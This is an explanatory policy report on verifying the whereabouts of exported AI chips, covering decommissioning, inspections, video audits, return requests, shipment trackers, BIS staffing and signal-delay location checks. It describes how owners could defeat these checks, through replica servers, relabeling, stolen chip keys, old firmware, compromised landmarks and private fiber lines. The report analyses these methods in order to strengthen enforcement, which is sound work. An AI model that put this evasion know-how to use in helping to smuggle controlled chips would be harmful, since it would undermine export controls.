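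Warranty repairs can also confuse the record, because a manufacturer may keep a faulty module, repair it and later send it to a different customer. If the repair center moves the package to a new circuit board, the chip keeps its internal key but is now on a board with a different serial number. A registry that tracked only boards would then show one missing chip and one unexplained new one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends verified decommissioning for any chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, similar to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, so that nobody can quietly resell it. Proof would have to show that the scrapped object was the registered chip and that nobody could use it afterwards.

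The witness has to identify the chip before it is destroyed, because the fragments can't be traced to a particular chip. A working chip can prove its identity by signing a random challenge. For a dead chip, the witness has to rely on serial numbers and markings, and a smuggler could put a working module's label on a dead one and have the dead one shredded instead. Markings on the package itself are better evidence than a sticker on the board. After identification, the chip should stay in the witness's sight or under seal, because a recycler could make far more money by selling a working chip than by scrapping it.

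The recycler needs to crush or shred the chip's package to destroy the die inside. A module that will not start may only have a fault in its power circuits, and cutting through the edge of its board would leave the package intact. A skilled repairer can sometimes move an intact package to another board. After the destruction, the chipmaker could revoke the chip's certificate. Revocation would not stop a chip that had not really been destroyed from computing, but if the chip ever answered another challenge, the registry's operator would know that the report of its destruction was false.

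## Inspections, video checks and return requests

Paperwork can be complete and consistent while the chips it describes are in another country, so someone eventually has to look at the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe four ways to do this: a visit to the data center, a video link through fixed cameras, a video tour directed by a distant auditor, and a demand to send in specific chips. BIS staff could carry out any of these checks, as could private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet.

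### On-site inspection

Inspectors compare what is in the building with what the records say should be there. Avellar and Grunewald's version runs as follows:

1. Before the visit, the company hands over its license, end-use statement, shipping logs, list of serial numbers and plan of the racks. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors.
2. On arrival, the inspectors check those people's credentials.
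3. They count the chips and read the serial numbers of a random sample.
4. They test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved a label.
5. They take photographs marked with the time and place, and copy the matching inventory records.
6. They write a report, which may lead to another visit or affect the renewal of the license.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but it is the most intrusive of the four and takes a lot of labor. They would reserve it for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found something odd. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. It would accept periodic on-site audits as one option, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

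A visit shows only what was in the building that day, and the servers could be gone the next morning. The more serious weakness is that the owner controls the building and can prepare it before the visit.

### The alleged replica servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed the indictment in the Super Micro case, which charges three men. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The charges are allegations, and all three men are presumed innocent. Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company stated in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

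According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team.

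After the compliance team noticed the buyer's growing orders, it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for its servers. Sun is accused of using a hair dryer to relabel replicas before the Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations in the warehouse.

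If the allegations are true, fairly simple checks would have made the deception much harder. Inspectors could have picked a few servers themselves, opened the cases and challenged the chips inside. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, one test is enough. If half of them are, five random tests have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one replica. Checking visitors' credentials against a list supplied in advance would have made it harder to impersonate a lawyer's assistant, and a call to the landlord might have exposed the leases.

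An inspector who finds servers boxed in a warehouse should also ask why they haven't been installed. Servers are expensive and bring in no revenue until they are running, so a buyer with a real data center would normally want to install them quickly. A delay can have an innocent cause, such as a late power connection, but the inspector could ask to see the unfinished site.

### How many chips to check

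Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share *d* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula used for sampling export papers.

When 5 percent of the chips are missing, a single check has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 59 checks in a row find nothing wrong is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5 percent. Fifty-nine checks will therefore find a gap about 95 percent of the time. Smaller losses need many more checks:

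| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total stock unless the stock is small. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand, but inspectors would need 45 at a company with only 100 modules, five of them missing.

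These figures assume that every chip is equally likely to be chosen and that the owner can't predict the choice. An owner who knew which 59 serial numbers the inspectors wanted could keep those chips and sell the rest. Short notice also matters, because an owner with a month's warning could borrow back the chosen chips and show them to the inspectors. A flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours.

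The sample also has to be random across sites. Suppose a company has 20 data centers of equal size and has emptied one of them. Five percent of its chips are missing, but an inspector who picks one site at random and checks 59 chips there has only a 5 percent chance of finding out, because the chips at each site are either all present or all missing. Visiting ten of the sites raises the chance to 50 percent. This is a handicap for on-site inspections, since the cost of travel encourages inspectors to check many chips at a few sites. Video checks and return requests can spread the same number of checks over many sites.

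Convincing replicas also make checks less likely to detect missing chips. If 5 percent of the chips are missing and the owner has replaced half of those with replicas that pass inspection, 59 checks will find a problem only about 78 percent of the time. If the owner has replaced all of them with replicas that always pass, no number of checks will help.

### Fixed cameras and directed tours

Video lets inspectors check a data center without traveling to it. In what Avellar and Grunewald call a remote video inspection, the data center installs fixed cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do at some sites, and connects them to BIS or an auditor over an encrypted link that the auditor controls. Each camera must be in view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers or moves it is recorded. Each camera also holds a secret key that proves which device recorded the footage, and it stamps the footage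 with the time and its location. Laser scanners could provide a second, independent source of evidence by detecting movement around the servers.

Most of the burden on the company comes at the start, when it has to let someone install the equipment. Suitable cameras may be hard to find. The models that nuclear inspectors use are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial camera with a suitable security certificate but could not tell whether it also recorded location and time.

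An auditor-directed walkthrough needs no permanent equipment. A member of the data center's staff carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions:

1. The staff member shows the outside of the building, the server rooms and the labels on the racks.
2. The auditor names a rack or server without warning and asks to see inside it.
3. The staff member holds up a code that the auditor has just supplied, to show that the video is live.
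4. The auditor compares the serial numbers, the layout and the number of racks with the company's records.

Each walkthrough takes staff time, but the method suits sites where fixed cameras are impractical. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as moderately effective. They worry mainly that software could replace the live picture with a synthetic one, so they want the auditor's requests to be unpredictable.

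Genuine video can also mislead. A code held up to the camera proves that the footage is recent, but not that the building is in Malaysia. The camera's key proves which camera recorded the footage, but that camera could be filming a replica server. An auditor could make such deception harder by asking a chip to sign challenges during the tour and then telling the staff member to unplug the server that supposedly contains it. If the signatures continued, the chip would have to be somewhere else. If they stopped, an accomplice might still have disconnected a distant chip at the same moment, though repeating this for one randomly chosen server after another would require good coordination.

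### Sending chips back

A random return request, a version of the random checks that Fist and Grunewald proposed, gives owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, to reduce the risk that the owner ships a chip from somewhere it should not be. Staff at the office compare each chip with the records and return it. A late arrival prompts an investigation even if the chip is the right one.

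To return a chip, the owner has to switch off a server and remove a module, but does not have to admit visitors. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock while the module is away. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the extra work would be small compared with the repairs data centers already do. That depends on the size of the program. At the replacement rate they cite, about 0.45 percent a year, owners of a million chips would swap about 4,500 annually. Requesting 59 chips every two weeks would add 1,534 removals a year, about a third more. The program that Fist and Grunewald costed in 2023 could inspect 30,000 chips a year, more than six times the number of ordinary replacements.

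The government would also have to provide each office with secure storage, a procedure for receiving chips and staff who could recognize a fake. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They rate return requests as highly effective, equal to on-site inspections and better than video checks. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown center, disagree. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that the center had tested whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections and video checks did not meet the security criterion.

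The disagreement comes partly from different standards. Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can beat it. CSET was deciding which methods BIS should initially let companies choose from, and a company that wanted to hide something would choose the weakest.

CSET's caution looks justified if the receiving office only reads serial numbers. The owner packs the box, so it could contain a replica or a different chip with the requested chip's label, as Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn. Attestation would prevent much of this substitution, because a substitute could not produce the right signature. The office would need a compatible server to switch the module on, which is a modest expense for a few locations.

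Returning a genuine chip shows that it has not vanished, but reveals little about which building it came from. A smuggler who could get the chip back from China within the deadline would still pass the check. That would be difficult for a smuggler who had sold the chip to a stranger, but easier for a company that had moved it to its own data center across the border.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

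All four checks work best after the chips have reached a data center. US authorities have placed secret trackers in some shipments to follow them in transit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the authorities used them only in shipments already under investigation (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, republished by The Nation Thailand, 2025). Five people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro.

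The tracking devices were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. BIS is typically involved in the tracking, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes take part. Dell said it was not aware of such a tracking program, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products. The government needs either a warrant or the company's consent to track a shipment, according to *Reason*.

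Trackers can show investigators routes that don't appear on any invoice, which helps them build criminal cases. But smugglers know to look for trackers, and one of Reuters' sources had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS has few people to carry out checks abroad. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, BIS put the number at 25 and sought to raise it to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The officers are responsible for every kind of controlled export, not only chips. If each of the 25 made one visit a week for 50 weeks, they would make 1,250 visits a year.

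The Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. A low percentage can be enough, since 299 random checks would probably reveal a 1 percent loss in a stock of any size. It is a bigger problem if nobody acts on the results. Another audit by the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS lacked detailed procedures for checking end users, and that inspectors had not submitted some of their evidence to supervisors. BIS staff also did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable result. That audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so it does not show how BIS handles chip cases today.

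More money would help, but BIS would also have to plan how to use it. GAO found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. The 2027 budget request would bring the total to 1,077, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

Accredited private auditors could add capacity faster than BIS can train and post new officers. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is a reason to have BIS choose who makes each visit, rather than the company under inspection.

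## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

BIS could check far more chips if nobody had to travel to see them. Most working AI chips sit in servers with a network connection, so in principle each one could report its position every week. But the owner controls the building, the server and the connection, and in a smuggling case has a reason to falsify the report.

### Why satellites and network addresses are weaker

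A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, usually to within 3 to 100 meters, which is more precise than export enforcement needs. But the metal and electrical noise of a data center can block the signals, and AI chips have no antenna to receive them. The signals are also easy to fake. A 2024 think tank paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), cites an attack on GPS that cost its inventors about $200. In another test, researchers steered a yacht off course with fake signals, and its instruments did not detect the change.

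Galileo, the European satellite system, now signs its civilian signals digitally, which makes them harder to forge. An implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests adding Galileo antennas at data centers near the borders of restricted countries. A rooftop antenna would show only its own location, so someone would still have to prove that the chips were in the building below.

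Network addresses are even less reliable. Commercial databases match the numerical address of each device on the internet to a place, but Abdou (2015), in *Internet Location Verification*, notes that a user can defeat the lookup with a virtual private network, which forwards traffic through a computer elsewhere. A chip in Shanghai whose traffic passes through Kuala Lumpur would appear to be in Malaysia.

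### One measurement, step by step

Delay-based location verification relies on a limit that the owner cannot change, the speed of light. A landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a message and times the reply. A basic version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner sets the data center's firewall to let the messages through. The chip's server opens an encrypted connection to the landmark and presents the chip's certificate.
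2. The landmark generates a random challenge, sends it and records the time.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, as in any other attestation.
4. The server returns the signed reply, and the landmark records the time again.
5. The landmark checks the signature and subtracts the first time from the second to get the round-trip time.
6. It repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and converts the shortest round trip into a maximum distance.

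The challenge has to be random, because a chip that could predict it could reply early and appear closer than it was. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could reply in the chip's place. The chip does not need an accurate clock, since the landmark does all the timing.

Most AI chips cannot handle the network side of this exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. The implementation plan requires that this processor be able to pass on the chip's signatures but not produce them.

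### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. During a round trip of *t* milliseconds, a signal in fiber covers at most 200*t* kilometers. Half of that is the greatest distance the chip can be from the landmark:

maximum distance in fiber = 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometers

Radio and laser links can be faster than fiber. A cautious verifier can therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which nothing can exceed:

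strict maximum distance = 300*t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* kilometers

Neither formula requires the outbound and return trips to take equally long. If the chip is *d* kilometers away, the signal has to travel at least 2*d* kilometers in total, however the time is split between the two trips.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometers under the fiber bound and within 1,200 kilometers under the strict one. Both bounds exclude mainland China, whose nearest part, the south coast of Hainan island, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. Only the fiber bound excludes Jakarta, which is about 900 kilometers from Singapore.

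| Round-trip time to Singapore | Fiber bound | Strict bound | Is mainland China excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes, on both bounds |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | Yes, on both bounds |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km | Yes, on both bounds |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | 2,850 km | Only on the fiber bound |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away. A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds could be in Guangzhou, or it could be in the same building as the landmark, behind a badly configured network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time one-sided evidence for this reason. An operator can add delay but cannot reduce it below the signal's travel time.

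### Proving a region and finding a position

Enforcing export controls mostly requires determining whether a chip could be in a restricted country, which IAPS treats as a separate and much easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere. An error of 500 kilometers hardly matters in São Paulo, an ocean away from China, but it would make the check useless in Taipei, roughly 170 kilometers from the Chinese coast. To exclude China, a landmark in Taipei would need a reply within about 1.7 milliseconds if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in fiber, or 1.1 milliseconds if they are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

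Some license conditions need more precision than timing can offer. Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centers, is separated from Singapore by a strait about a kilometer wide in places. Moving a chip across it can require a US license, but the extra kilometer each way adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the signal's round trip. A registry that lists a chip's exact building would need inspections or other evidence to confirm it.

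The yes-or-no question also lets owners disclose less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure device could contact the landmark itself, measure the delay and report only that it was in an allowed area. The device would then need its own trustworthy clock. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft internet specification, describes a similar proof for cloud computers, in which a machine shows cryptographically that it is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates.

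### Why the real bound is looser

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometers instead of about 7,500. The delay can be far out of proportion to the distance. Round trips from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds in the data IAPS used, slightly longer than those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away.

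Congestion adds more time, because messages wait at busy equipment. Work inside the server also adds time, because the processor has to pass the challenge to the AI chip and the chip has to sign it. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the fiber bound, so a chip that took 5 milliseconds to sign would seem to be up to 500 kilometers further away. The landmark could subtract a standard signing time, but only if no chip could sign faster than that. Otherwise a fast chip would appear closer than it was.

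All these effects can only lengthen the round trip, so the shortest of 20 measurements is the best. Averaging would mix in the extra delays. If four replies take 9, 12, 9.5 and 31 milliseconds, the landmark uses 9. Repeating the measurement cannot remove the delay from a detour that every message takes, or the minimum time the chip needs to sign.

IAPS used real network data to show how much the choice of bound matters. In its example, the nearest landmark to a chip in Tokyo is in Osaka, about 400 kilometers away, and the round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds. The fiber bound places the chip within 933 kilometers of Osaka, just short of China's northeastern border. If the owner had secretly sent the chip to Shanghai, the round trip would take 48.48 milliseconds and the bound would be 4,848 kilometers, so the check could not confirm that the chip was outside China.

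Under the strict bound, however, the legitimate chip in Tokyo would also fail. Its limit would be 1,400 kilometers from Osaka, which would not rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometers away. After a moderate amount of testing, IAPS thought that the strict bound might fail to clear legitimate chips in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, so the strict bound requires a denser network of landmarks.

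Calibration can make the estimate tighter but less certain. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, landmarks at known distances from one another time the messages they exchange. The protocol then fits a curve to distance against delay, with about 95 percent of the observations below it. The curve gives the maximum distance for each delay, and because it reflects how slow the local network is, that distance is usually well below 100*t* kilometers. But about 5 percent of the observations lie above the curve, so some devices are further away than it allows. This is the more dangerous kind of error in an export check, because a chip just across a border could pass.

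### Combining several landmarks

The signal delay from one landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle. The delay from a second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 kilometers apart, and the delays show that a chip is within 600 kilometers of the first and 700 of the second. The overlap is a lens 300 kilometers wide (600 + 700 − 1,000) and about 830 kilometers long. A third landmark, off to one side, can rule out one end of the lens.

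If the circles do not overlap, at least one measurement or recorded landmark position must be wrong. *BFT-PoLoc* tolerates a limited share of faulty or dishonest landmarks by looking for the region that best fits the rest.

Abdou developed another way to check a claimed location, using three verifiers that form a triangle around it. The verifiers estimate their distances to the device and calculate the areas of the three smaller triangles that the device forms with each pair of verifiers. These areas add up to the area of the large triangle if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. Because delays are noisy, the test allows some tolerance and repeats the measurement many times.

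Abdou's verifiers also estimate the delay in each direction separately and use the smaller estimate. If a message takes 3 milliseconds to arrive and the reply takes 9, half the round trip is 6 milliseconds, but the 3-millisecond leg gives a much better estimate of the distance. In tests on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, the method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97 percent) in which the device was more than 200 kilometers from its claimed location.

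### Prototypes and field measurements

There is still little evidence from AI hardware. Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100, but give no figures for its accuracy. Nvidia later confirmed that it was developing its own version.

Alpay and Alpay made the most detailed measurements on rented AI chips, aiming to let cloud customers check a provider's claims without special access. Their first test timed messages between a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, and 30 public landmarks. Each delay set a maximum distance from a landmark, and the smallest was 3,168 kilometers. That excluded New York, Mumbai and Singapore, but it could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

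The researchers got much better results by having many probes contact the rented machine through RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices in homes, offices and data centers. For a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 probes responded. One reported a delay that was physically impossible for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. The remaining 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the data center where the provider said it was, and excluded all 11 alternative sites. The nearest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 kilometers away, given the speed of light in fiber.

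One probe in the same city narrows down a chip's location more than a hundred on other continents. For an older Nvidia chip, the V100, 167 probes placed the machine within 270 kilometers of its stated site. The number of probes was almost the same as before, but the tightest circle had a radius of 298 kilometers because the closest usable probe was further away.

These tests measured network delay but not the time an AI chip needs to sign a challenge, because the probes timed only the server's connection. The researchers compared their results with the providers' stated locations but did not visit the buildings to confirm them.

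Studies of ordinary computers point to similar accuracy over larger areas. The implementation plan cites research that located machines with a median error below 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. This means up to half of the estimates could have been off by more than 100 kilometers.

CSET estimates that signal delay can locate an AI chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates about 50 miles (80 kilometers). At the speed of light in fiber, 50 miles corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, almost exactly what the nearest probe measured for the B200. Twenty miles would require a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds, including the time spent inside the server, and a landmark in or very near the same city. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 kilometers when landmarks are plentiful,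 but these give a best guess at the position and do not rule out other locations.

### Where to put landmarks and what they cost

IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks worldwide would probably be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from China. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one for each major city or subregion. Locating chips accurately everywhere would take more landmarks, though AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 could be enough.

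A planner can estimate each landmark's range. In the Tokyo example, the fiber bound was about 2.3 times the true distance. If the network around Singapore were equally indirect, a landmark there could rule out Hainan for chips up to about 850 kilometers away. Under the strict bound, that range would fall to about 570 kilometers. Kuala Lumpur would be within range under either bound, but Bangkok, about 1,400 kilometers from Singapore, would need its own landmark.

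The best place for a landmark depends on network routes as well as distance. The implementation plan recommends placing landmarks in data centers with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. In countries with less developed networks, a message between two local cities may travel through a foreign exchange, so a landmark in the same country as the chip could get a misleadingly slow reply. Planners would have to measure these routes first, and again as the network changed.

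The equipment is cheap because an ordinary rented server can do the work. IAPS tentatively estimates that each landmark would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, so fifty would cost at most $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for the network is much higher, at $2.5–12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. At IAPS's highest annual rate, $2.5 million would pay for about 380 servers, so the larger budget could support a network dense enough to locate chips as well as clear them. If the network covered a million chips, even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per chip.

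### How often to check

Each measurement is so quick that cost hardly limits how often BIS could ask for one. If a million chips exchanged 20 messages with each of three landmarks every week, the network would handle about 100 exchanges a second.

A stolen or resold chip has to be unplugged, shipped and installed again before anyone in another country can use it. With weekly checks, BIS would usually learn within about a week that the chip had stopped replying. More frequent checks would give an earlier warning but also pick up more repairs and network failures. The implementation plan would compare measurements taken over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious results persisted.

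Regular checks also create a record of each chip's response times. If a chip in Bangkok has replied in 2 milliseconds for six months and then starts taking 30, it may have moved, or the data center may have changed its internet provider. A network change is more likely if every chip in the building slows down on the same day, but if only 64 do, BIS has a reason to ask about them.

### Chips that cannot reply

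A chip can reply only while it is switched on and connected. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method therefore gives no information during shipping and warehousing. It also cannot detect a diversion while it is happening. Spare and broken modules do not reply either, so inspectors would still have to check those.

Some owners keep their AI servers off the public internet for security. They could allow the challenges through a single controlled gateway, which would add a little delay, or accept visits from inspectors instead.

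BIS could limit the gap after export by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply, with extensions for buyers who could show that their data center was unfinished. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, thousands of replicas would have missed such a deadline, which could have alerted BIS before the company shipped more servers.

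## How location checks can be deceived and what limits the deception

A chip's owner can delay the chip's replies but cannot make them arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Delay checks are hard to deceive mainly because of this limit. Suppose a company has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur and secretly moved it to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers from a landmark in Singapore. The round trip to Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber, and at least 17 by any other means. If BIS clears only chips that reply to the landmark within 13 milliseconds, the chip in Guangzhou cannot pass, whatever the company does to its network.

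In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that location pings "can be routed through proxy networks or disabled with relative ease." The proxy objection does not apply to checks that measure delay, because routing a message through another computer adds delay and makes the chip look further away. Pings can, however, be disabled easily, for example by unplugging a cable.

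The guarantee holds only if the private key stays inside the chip, the chip runs genuine firmware, the landmarks are honest, and the chip is online.

### Slower and faster replies

O'Gara and colleagues recommend that if a slow reply leaves open the possibility that a chip is in a restricted country, the regulator should act as if it might be there. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an overly large area of possible locations would itself indicate suspicious behavior. IAPS is more cautious because a bad connection also enlarges that area, and regulators would find it very difficult to distinguish from deliberate delay. A slow reply is therefore a good reason to question the chip's owner, but weak evidence of wrongdoing.

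Assuming the worst works only if BIS treats each delay as an upper limit on distance. Some geolocation programs instead use delays to calculate the most likely position, which an owner can shift by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which Gill and colleagues moved a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometers, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. If BIS treats the delay as an upper limit, extra delay only enlarges the circle around the landmark that contains the chip.

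An owner can also avoid some of the public internet's delay by leasing a private line in an existing cable (known as dark fiber). If the connection from Guangzhou to Singapore were as indirect as the one from Tokyo to Osaka, a round trip would take about 60 milliseconds. A perfectly straight private line would reduce that to 26, which is still twice the limit. But if BIS had calibrated its distances to the slow local network, it would convert 26 milliseconds into only about 1,130 kilometers and wrongly conclude that the chip was outside China. Calibration lets more chips pass when their owners report their locations truthfully, but it also makes the check easier to beat with an unusually fast line.

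Radio or laser links could in theory beat the bound set by the speed of light in fiber, but not the strict bound set by its speed in a vacuum, and switching between fiber and another medium adds delay. Investigators can also trace the route that messages take and ask internet providers whether it looks normal. IAPS leaves open whether investigators could reliably detect a private line, and found no published calculation of how much time such a line would save.

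Few of the field tests involved anyone trying to deceive the location check. Alpay and Alpay ruled out wrong locations from a list of candidate sites, but nobody was trying to make a machine appear to be at one of them. Abdou's tests included false location claims, but they used research computers rather than AI chips. The limit set by the speed of light doesn't need testing, but how much cheating real networks allow within that limit is still largely unmeasured.

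### Stolen keys and altered firmware

If an owner could read a chip's private key and copy it to another device, that device could stay in Kuala Lumpur and answer challenges while the real chip was used in China. Its signatures would be valid and its replies fast. Adding landmarks would not help, because they would correctly measure the other device's location.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel think an owner might be able to extract it with specialized laboratory equipment, but they do not report doing so. So far, claims about how well these keys resist extraction rest mainly on argument. O'Gara and colleagues list how to protect keys from chip owners as an open research question. Much of chip security was developed to protect users from outsiders, whereas here the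 suspected attacker owns the chip and can work on it in private.

Each chip has its own key, so a thief who had to attack the silicon to get it would need to repeat the work for every chip and might ruin some of them. But a software flaw that exposed the keys could affect every chip of the same model until the maker fixed it.

Chip designers can respond with several layers of protection, including circuits that disable the chip or erase its data when they detect tampering. Physical fingerprints might expose a copied key, but nobody has shown that they can withstand attack. For now, occasional inspections are the most dependable backup, because an inspector can check whether a device looks and performs like an H200, which it doesn't need to do to sign challenges over a network.

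Firmware controls what the chip does with its key. Attestation should reveal modified firmware, but an owner might reinstall an old version that the maker approved before discovering a flaw in it. Rollback protection is meant to make the chip refuse old versions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100 appears to have this protection, but it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. BIS could also refuse to clear any chip that reported outdated firmware, but this would work only if the part of the chip that makes the report was still trustworthy.

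Altered firmware that let the owner copy the chip's key would have the same effect as any other key theft. Firmware that did not expose the key could do little to defeat a check timed by the landmark, because it cannot shorten the signal's travel time. It would be much more dangerous if the chip measured its own location and reported only whether it had passed. The implementation plan for location verification reduces this risk by relying on the landmarks' clocks.

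### Dishonest landmarks

A landmark is an ordinary server, so an intruder could change its clock or falsify its records. Its recorded location may also be wrong, as it was for one probe in Alpay and Alpay's test.

Suppose an intruder controls a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and makes it report a 2-millisecond reply from the chip in Guangzhou. An uncompromised landmark in Singapore measures 60 milliseconds, which is consistent with the false report because a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection could also take that long. A landmark in Hong Kong could show that the chip was nearby, but only if the owner did not delay the chip's replies to it. Relying on a simple majority of landmarks around the world therefore gives little protection. Requiring fast replies to several landmarks near the registered site, run by different companies, is safer because an intruder would have to control all of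 them.

IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometers. *BFT-PoLoc* is designed to tolerate a limited share of bad landmarks, but all the landmarks that one intruder could reach together must fit within that share. Landmarks inside a hostile country are especially exposed because its agents could physically reach the machines. Operators can lock the landmark servers in cages, restrict them to the few programs they need, and use attestation to check that nobody has altered those programs.

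An attacker could also flood landmarks with traffic so that they could not respond to any chip. This would make many chips that are where they should be appear to have stopped responding, but it would not help a smuggled chip pass a location check.

### When a chip stops answering

Silence is the easiest way to avoid a location check, and it often has an innocent cause. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 percent a year, roughly 87 chips in every million would fail permanently in an average week. Others would be offline for maintenance. BIS would need ways to tell the causes apart:

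| Possible cause | What BIS could check |
|---|---|
| Network or landmark fault | Whether other chips at the site are silent, and whether replies soon resume |
| Broken chip | The faulty module, the warranty record and the replacement's identity |
| Storage | Whether the chip answers a challenge when an inspector switches it on |
| Isolated network | Whether the owner declared the site in advance, and what inspectors find there |
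| Diversion | Whether the owner can produce the chip at all |

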